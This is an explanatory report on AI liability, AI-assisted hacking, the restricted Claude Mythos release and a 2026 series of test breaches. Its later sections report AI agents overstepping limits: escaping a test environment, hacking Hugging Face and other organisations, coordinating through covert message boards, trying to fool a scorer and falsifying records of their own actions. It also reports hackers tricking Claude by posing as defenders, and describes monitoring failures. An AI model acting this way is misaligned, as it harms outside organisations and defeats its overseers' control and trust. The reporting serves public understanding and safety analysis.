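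A product this popular also turns up in many tragedies by coincidence. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. Roughly an eighth of the world's population uses ChatGPT every week, so if its users were like everyone else, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Its users are not a random sample, so this is only a rough figure, but it is large enough that a list of deaths among users can't establish that the product is dangerous.

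A transcript can be much stronger evidence in a single case, especially if the chatbot encouraged a plan hours before a death, but it doesn't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, for which others aren't liable, though there are exceptions. Lawsuits by states largely avoid these problems because, under consumer protection law, a state can generally win by showing that a company misled customers about safety, without proving what caused any one death.

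### When liability makes safety pay

The possibility of paying damages gives a company a reason to prevent harm that would otherwise fall on others. If a safeguard prevents *n* serious harms a year, *q* is the chance that the company ends up paying for each one, and *D* is the average payment, then the safeguard pays for itself when its yearly cost is less than

*n* × *q* × *D*.

Suppose a safeguard would prevent 100 harms a year, each worth $10 million in damages. If victims collect in 10% of cases, the company should be willing to spend up to $100 million a year on it. If causation is so hard to prove that they collect in only 2%, the most it should be willing to spend falls to $20 million, even though the safeguard prevents the same amount of harm.

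Lawsuits also affect companies through discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, discovery could establish who decided not to call the police. A company that expects such scrutiny may make decisions more carefully, but it may also write less down. A worse risk is that companies will monitor users less if courts punish them for what they noticed and not for what they should have noticed. OpenAI can argue that it knew nothing of the Florida gunman's plans, whereas the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' case rests on what its own monitoring found. This is one reason to give companies that report incidents some relief from liability.

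Insurance could turn uncertain future damages into a yearly premium. An insurer can charge less for a product with good safeguards or refuse to cover one without them. But the Financial Times reported in late 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. Insurers are used to risks like car crashes, which happen mostly independently, whereas a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. If insurers withdraw, AI companies bear more of the risk themselves but can't get lower premiums by being careful.

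Damage to companies' reputations seems to have affected users less than politicians. ChatGPT gained about 300 million weekly users in the year after the Raines sued OpenAI. Parents and schools may be wary despite this growth, which would help explain why the company built a version for teenagers.

Lawsuits work fairly well for consumer products. Harms are frequent enough for companies to learn from them, victims can often identify the maker, and OpenAI or Google can afford to pay damages for a single death. In a rare catastrophe, the company's total assets limit what it can lose, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. If an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, removing that risk is worth $10 billion a year to society. To a company with $500 billion in assets, it is worth at most $500 million a year, or 5% as much. Any payment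 would also come after the damage, and the catastrophe might leave no court able to order it.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in 2024. When a smaller accident shows that a company risked a catastrophe, courts could add punitive damages for the larger harm that might have happened, and the law could require companies to carry insurance. Companies would then have to pay for near misses, while they still have the money to do so. But a court would have to estimate a danger about which experts disagree widely, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss. For an accident that did $1 million of harm, that would usually mean less than $10 million, too little to change the plans of a company spending billions on its next model.

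## AI-run hacking campaigns and the restricted release of Claude Mythos

Lawsuits do little to deter hackers who work for a foreign state, because courts can rarely reach them. When such hackers use an AI model, most of the response has to come from the model's maker and the organisations at risk. Anthropic disclosed a case of this kind in November 2025. In April 2026 it withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of the model's hacking ability, although no one was known to have used it in an attack.

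### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that hackers were using Claude Code, its AI tool for programmers, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

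Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as looking for weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator for two to ten minutes. The hackers got Claude to take part by posing as employees of security firms testing defences. The attack lasted long enough for Anthropic to detect it. Over the next ten days, the company closed the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its filters for hacking requests. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic did.

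Some outside experts questioned how autonomous the campaign was (Live Science, *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*). Dan Tentler, a cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs (PC Gamer, *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*). A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that Anthropic had not published a single "indicator of compromise", a technical trace that other organisations could look for in their own networks. A columnist for SC Media pointed out that disclosures of state espionage usually come with statements from victims, help from government agencies and analysis by independent researchers.

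The attribution to China therefore depends largely on trusting Anthropic. Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the speed and volume of requests, so it is less precise than it looks. It may also understate the human role, since someone who picks the target and approves the break-in may do little of the work but make the most important decisions. Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check everything. Anthropic would probably have left this out if it only wanted to advertise its model.

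Anthropic said it continues to release such models because defenders need the same abilities. It added that its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the data from the attack.

### A shock without an attack

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

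Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*).

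The shock in this case was a demonstrated capability. Anthropic chose when to reveal it, so it was an external shock for banks, governments and rival developers but not for Anthropic. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk, and that by early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models. Mythos seems to have alarmed officials at least as much as the 2025 espionage campaign, which had real victims. This is probably partly because flaws in every major operating system concern everybody, whereas the campaign had about 30 targets.

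Many security professionals thought the reaction was excessive. Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, told Insurance Journal that Mythos was "a real technical advance" but that nobody yet knew how its abilities would carry over to actual attacks.

### How large the advance was

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates two skills an attacker needs: finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit, which means working out how to use the vulnerability to do something unauthorised.

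Claude Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploit development. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend. Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models as equal, partly because they used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests. The British government's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview was a step up in a field that was already improving quickly (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

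The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners had just received a great deal of free computing, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same amount. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview produced five reports for them, one of which described a real but minor vulnerability. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding vulnerabilities were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

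### Nine weeks later

On 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model of this class to the public. Eighteen days later, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it announced the release of one such model, Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, went to trusted partners, according to mythos.one, an unofficial site about the models.

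Outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards improved a lot in those eighteen days or Anthropic was already close to finishing them in May. But OpenAI had meanwhile launched GPT-5.5, and nine weeks fits the race models' prediction that a company seldom holds back alone for long. Anthropic has kept one part of the restriction, the sorting of customers. In October it expanded its programme for verified security professionals into three tiers of access, with looser safeguards for those who qualify, and moved Glasswing's members into one of the tiers.

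An AI company can also profit from announcing that its product is dangerous. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that readers should treat the documents accompanying new models as advertising to customers and investors. Saying that a model is too good at hacking to sell implies that it is very good at programming. Glasswing also introduced the model to some of the world's largest software buyers, who would later pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that it reads and $125 per million that it writes. Anthropic valued its $100 million in credits at its own prices, so they cost the company less than that. It also presented the danger as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, a goal that favors American AI companies like Anthropic.

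The warning may still have been true. Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales, and it showed the model to Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI products and could have exposed an exaggerated claim. The outside tests support the claim about exploits more than the claim about discovering flaws. The security company VulnCheck, the best-known critic of Glasswing's results, also has a commercial interest, because it sells data that help customers decide which flaws to ignore.

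### Twice as many known flaws

VulnCheck's count of software vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November and stood at 100,222 that afternoon, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026).

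As with reports of AI incidents, a doubling in the number of reported flaws doesn't mean that the danger doubled, and many of these flaws had existed for years. Finding a flaw makes software safer if it gets fixed, but attackers who read the announcement before the fix is in place can exploit it.

According to VulnCheck, the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%, but the total number of vulnerabilities has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has too. VulnCheck had listed 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google's researchers also found exploitation had grown by almost 100%. The share may in fact have risen since 2025, when VulnCheck reported 422 exploited flaws among more than 40,000, or about 1%, according to CyberScoop's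 *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. The two counts may not be comparable, though, since the 2026 figure could include flaws published in earlier years.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. If AI mostly found trivial flaws, attackers would exploit a smaller share of them. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, but there is no sign that AI's discoveries are useless to attackers.

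Attackers are also exploiting vulnerabilities faster. The median time between a vulnerability's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. In June the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal agencies new deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities. The deadlines depend on four factors, including whether the system is reachable from the internet and whether attackers are already using the vulnerability. In the most serious cases, an agency has three days to fix the vulnerability and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

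### Finding is cheap, fixing is not

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The count falls at almost every step between a model flagging a possible flaw and the flaw being fixed.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
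| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 sent without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had thus patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) gives a much lower number of patches, 217, because it counts only the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had already noted a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202. Anthropic notes that maintainers sometimes ship a fix without announcing it, but this doesn't fully explain why its two records differ.

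Garrity also found that Claude overrated the severity of the flaws it discovered. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

However, the open-source count leaves out most of what Glasswing's partners did with their own products. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the count never includes flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Companies using a publicly available Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws within three weeks of Anthropic launching its scanning tool. Those companies were mostly repairing their own code with paid staff, whereas volunteer open-source maintainers have to read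 a stranger's report, reproduce the problem and write a fix in their spare time.

AI has made software flaws much easier to find, but the people who find them often leave the checking and repairing to the software's maintainers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. In October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws, which had made up over 90% of submissions in recent years. People must now post these reports in public, where more volunteers can help but attackers can also read them. This may be risky, because two Glasswing partners noticed that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

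GitHub and Microsoft tried filtering the reports instead. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. This moves the work of checking from volunteers back to the companies doing the searching, which have more resources for it.

Mythos itself accounts for little of the year's increase in published vulnerabilities. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of the vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of the total, and found that attackers had exploited two of them. The rest came from many other companies and researchers. Limiting access to one model therefore could not have stopped the increase, though the announcement may have prompted others to start searching for vulnerabilities.

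### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The outages drew attention to AI, but the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage (Associated Press, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, 2026).

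Clusters like this can happen by chance. If outages large enough for national news happened independently at an average rate of one a week (an invented figure), the chance of five or more in a particular week would be only about 0.4%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 17%. When such a week came, people who had spent months reading about AI and hacking already had an explanation.

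There was an indirect link in at least one case. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. Every patch changes a working system, and organisations in a hurry test patches less. If one patch in a thousand broke something important, an organisation installing all 1,400 of Microsoft's October fixes should expect one or two failures.

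Rushed patching caused the outages, so the remedy is better testing, more maintenance staff and deadlines that separate urgent flaws from the rest. A three-day deadline for every flaw would probably cause more outages than it prevented, since attackers never exploit most flaws. If AI-run attacks had caused the outages, a government might sensibly have restricted access to the strongest models.

### Tighter access and faster adoption

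Governments are likely to react to AI hacking by restricting the models and by hurrying to use them, and both reactions appeared in the spring of 2026. While the White House was considering rules on new releases, governments and large companies were pressing for access to models like Mythos, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). They wanted to know what they would face once attackers had the same tools.

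The two responses reduce different parts of the danger. Let A be the number of attackers with a capable model, v the chance that each one succeeds, and D the damage from a success. The expected loss is then

A × v × D.

Restricting access to the model lowers A, and using it to find and repair flaws in one's own systems lowers v. Halving both cuts the expected loss by three-quarters, so it makes sense for a government to attempt both at once.

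But wider use by defenders also makes it easier for attackers to get hold of the model. The hackers of 2025 got Claude's help by pretending to be defenders. If letting in enough defenders to halve v also triples A, the expected loss rises by half. This risk is the main argument for tiers of access, in which a company checks who its customers are before it loosens the safeguards. However, a small hospital or a volunteer project is less likely than a bank to have a security team that can apply.

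A restriction also applies only to companies that accept it or fall under the government's authority. The United States can't stop a Chinese group from using a Chinese model, so however strict its own rules are, it has a reason to strengthen its defences and perhaps to acquire the same capability for attack. Other countries have similarly limited control over American models. Glasswing's named launch partners, which got the model first, were all American organisations, so foreign governments had good reason to ask for access too or to fund models of their own.

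Holding a model back gives defenders time to fix flaws, but how much this helps depends on how quickly they can fix them. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development. On that trend, other leading models would have caught up by early November. By then, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Large companies probably did much better at repairing their own products. Open-source projects, though, would have benefited more from money to pay people to write patches than from a few more months without public access to the model. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups, which was 4% of what it offered in credits for using the model.

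## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and what AI companies did next

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos to keep it away from attackers, but a model can also attack outsiders while its developer is testing it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Within nine weeks, Anthropic, Meta and Google admitted that their models had also broken into outside organisations during tests.

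### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. It had relaxed the models' usual safeguards to see how much they could do. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and offline.

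*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents discovered a way to exchange messages. They had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

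Many of the agents had impossible exercises. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the exercises. But they believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the codes, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. OpenAI (2026) had first said, on 21 July, that the models were after the test's solutions. The outside investigators corrected that account five weeks later.

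The known damage was limited. The day after the disclosure, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the agents had obtained several credentials and some internal datasets, and that Hugging Face had found no evidence that they had altered its public models. The agents also used four accounts on four other online services. OpenAI said that the breach did not affect its customers' data.

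Hugging Face noticed the intruder before OpenAI did, and announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained full control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's security team to the agents, and the company admitted its role two days later.

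OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May a team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July security staff dealt with an outage that agents had caused, and wiped the agents' message board without understanding what it was. The tests then resumed, and within days the agents had built a new message board.

### Loss of control or poor security

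Experts disagreed about whether the models or the company had failed. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had not "gone rogue", because OpenAI asked it to solve a task and it cheated. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test seemed neither well isolated nor well monitored. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit nuclear plants, made a similar criticism in Booth (2026), *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. She said dangerous systems in those plants often have no physical connection to the internet, while OpenAI's agents could reach a service that was connected.

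OpenAI's own findings support this view. The company already had programs that check a model's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before acting) for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Both results come from tests OpenAI ran after the breach, when it knew what to look for, so they probably somewhat overstate how well these safeguards work.

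Others saw a loss of control, meaning that an AI system did something its developer didn't want and the developer failed to stop it in time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to solve the task. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and took part anyway. One waited until another agent posted a "GO" message and treated that as permission. Other agents recognised the activity as hacking and left. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had also researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small successful falsifications.

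The two readings can both be true. OpenAI had left out precautions it knew how to take, and the models behaved badly without them. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped test environments before and that nobody can close every gap a creative AI might find. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent a repeat.

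For rivals, though, it matters which failure was larger. If OpenAI was merely careless, a careful company has learned little about its own risk, but if capable models tend to do this under pressure, every developer should raise its estimate of that risk. The other companies could check whether their own models had done the same, because they had kept records of their tests.

### One disclosure after another

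On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching its records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three organisations in six of these runs, the first in April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

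In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was wrong because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company that ran the test environment. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued in all four of its runs, reaching several hundred rows of data. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, dismissed the possibility and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

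Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A company that checked a random 1% of those runs would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, so it could easily have kept missing them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of incident in the same month, after it deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of 122 attempts at a hacking exercise, agents had acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute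 flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes how agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept it. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no harm.

Mann then reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed a breach on 5 August and attributed it to an error by Irregular, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026).

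Google followed with its own disclosure on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal approached it. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, by guessing passwords in one case and finding login details online in the other two. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular ran this test too, and that Irregular says it told all the relevant companies in late July. Google had probably known for about seven weeks before it disclosed the incidents.

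| Whose models | When it happened | When it became public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8–19 July | 21 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, after Hugging Face had reported an unknown intruder |
| Anthropic | From April | 30 July | Anthropic searched its old tests |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, tested by AISI | 25–28 July | 4 August | AISI's security team noticed the activity |
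| Meta | No date given | 5 August | Meta confirmed a breach after press reports |
| Google | May | 18 September | Google confirmed the breaches after a press inquiry |

The cases are not independent, though together they look like a failure across the whole industry. Irregular says the same problem in its test environment led to the breaches by Claude, Muse Spark and Gemini. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) adds that OpenAI's models had also compromised outside organisations in Irregular's tests. Three of the four companies' disclosures may therefore reveal more about one supplier than about AI models in general.

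The AISI test is better evidence that the models were part of the problem. In October, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that it had replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, which did not reduce the attacks. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can't explain that result. Anthropic also trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model attacked systems outside its test environment, while Anthropic's public models did not behave nearly as badly, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The experiment suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour by fixing their training, and that isolating tests better would solve only part of the problem.

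### Why one disclosure led to others

No law seems to have required any of the four companies to publish. California and New York have laws on reporting serious AI incidents, but Booth explains that they apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that an earlier version would have covered the Hugging Face breach, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

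After OpenAI's announcement, other developers had a reason to search for similar incidents and knew roughly what to look for. Finding one was also less embarrassing. Anthropic could present its breaches as milder than OpenAI's, and it emphasized that its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, that it had found the incidents itself, and that its newest model had stopped on its own.

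Secrets also became harder to keep. Irregular knew about several companies' breaches, and reporters were asking every developer the same question. A company that thinks only of its own interest will disclose a breach if the cost of doing so is less than

*q* × *L*,

where *q* is the chance that the story comes out anyway and *L* is the loss if people learn that the company hid it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that disclosure costs $20 million in lost business and exposure would cost $100 million. At a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss from silence is $10 million, so the company says nothing. After a rival has gone first, disclosure might cost only $10 million and the chance of exposure might be 40%. Silence then has an expected cost of $40 million, and the company does better to publish.

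Anthropic's behaviour fits this account, though it may simply have thought publishing was right. It announced its findings nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, before any reporter forced it to. Meta and Google spoke publicly only after journalists had the story, so OpenAI's example was evidently not enough to get them to come forward.

Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google kept quiet about Gemini's breaches of three companies' systems because it did not regard them as "misalignment", meaning behaviour that goes against a developer's intentions. Google called them cases of mistaken identity and said that the model had "acted appropriately" by stopping. The three companies might disagree. If developers decide for themselves which breaches count, the public record will leave out the ones they can most easily explain away. METR has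 asked companies to log all such incidents and have independent investigators examine the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What the companies gave up

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and checked each type of work before restarting it. It also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks by trial and error and receives rewards for success. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

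| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold on 26 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models, announced on 26 September | No duration given |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
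| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models | From 23 July; running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |

OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If the system flags a serious problem, staff should stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Outside experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That was before the wider review of agents' activity, which by October was costing over $500,000 a day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build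 defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's 26 August post on its response doesn't mention such a contribution.

These costs are small for a company of OpenAI's size. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, and the pause covered only one stage of training for some models. The monitoring is a lasting expense, but if a company's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes in his model of the race, about seven weeks of growth would offset a 20% overhead. The delays probably cost more than the computing power, but OpenAI has given no figure for them.

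OpenAI and Anthropic say they moved staff and computing power to security and monitoring that summer, but neither has said that it cut its computing budget. Work on OpenAI's products continued. Altman wrote on X that the pause would affect "further-out releases" and that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon.

The clearest effect on a release came on 28 September, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said that the model was much better at completing tasks but that it had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Giving up a finished or nearly finished product just before its planned launch is a much stronger sign of changed priorities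 than adding a new monitoring system. Still, the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited a month or two at most for a model of that generation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. One shelved model is too little evidence to show a lasting change in how often OpenAI releases models.

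It is also unclear how much of this the breach caused. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its forthcoming Astra model, which had not taken part in the attack. Its safety policy, most of which dated from 2023, already committed it to pausing development at that level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although in its own posts it gave both Astra and the breach as reasons. The breach clearly caused the immediate halt in July. The later delays might have happened without it, but OpenAI would have found it easier to interpret its policy leniently if its agents had not just been seen hacking another company.

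Anthropic had made some of its largest sacrifices before anyone knew of the breaches. In April it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month after finding that some were broken or rewarded cheating. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for repair. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These measures show that a company may slow down because of problems it finds privately. They also make it harder to attribute everything Anthropic did after the breaches to the breaches themselves.

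### Competition, share sales and staff

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that this reversed the companies' usual roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic once had a policy of pausing training if a model became more capable than the company could control, but it weakened that commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

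OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival, Anthropic, said it didn't have to. That is some evidence against the race models' prediction that companies in a close race rarely hold back alone. But Anthropic had paused some of its training in the same weeks, so OpenAI lost less by slowing down than the public statements suggest. OpenAI's pauses also lasted only weeks, and it would take pauses of many months to contradict the prediction.

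Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to release impressive products and show growing revenue. But they also had to convince investors that they wouldn't suddenly face a ruinous lawsuit or a government ban, and another breach just before the sale could have done more damage than a late product. The planned sales may therefore have encouraged OpenAI to take visible but brief precautions.

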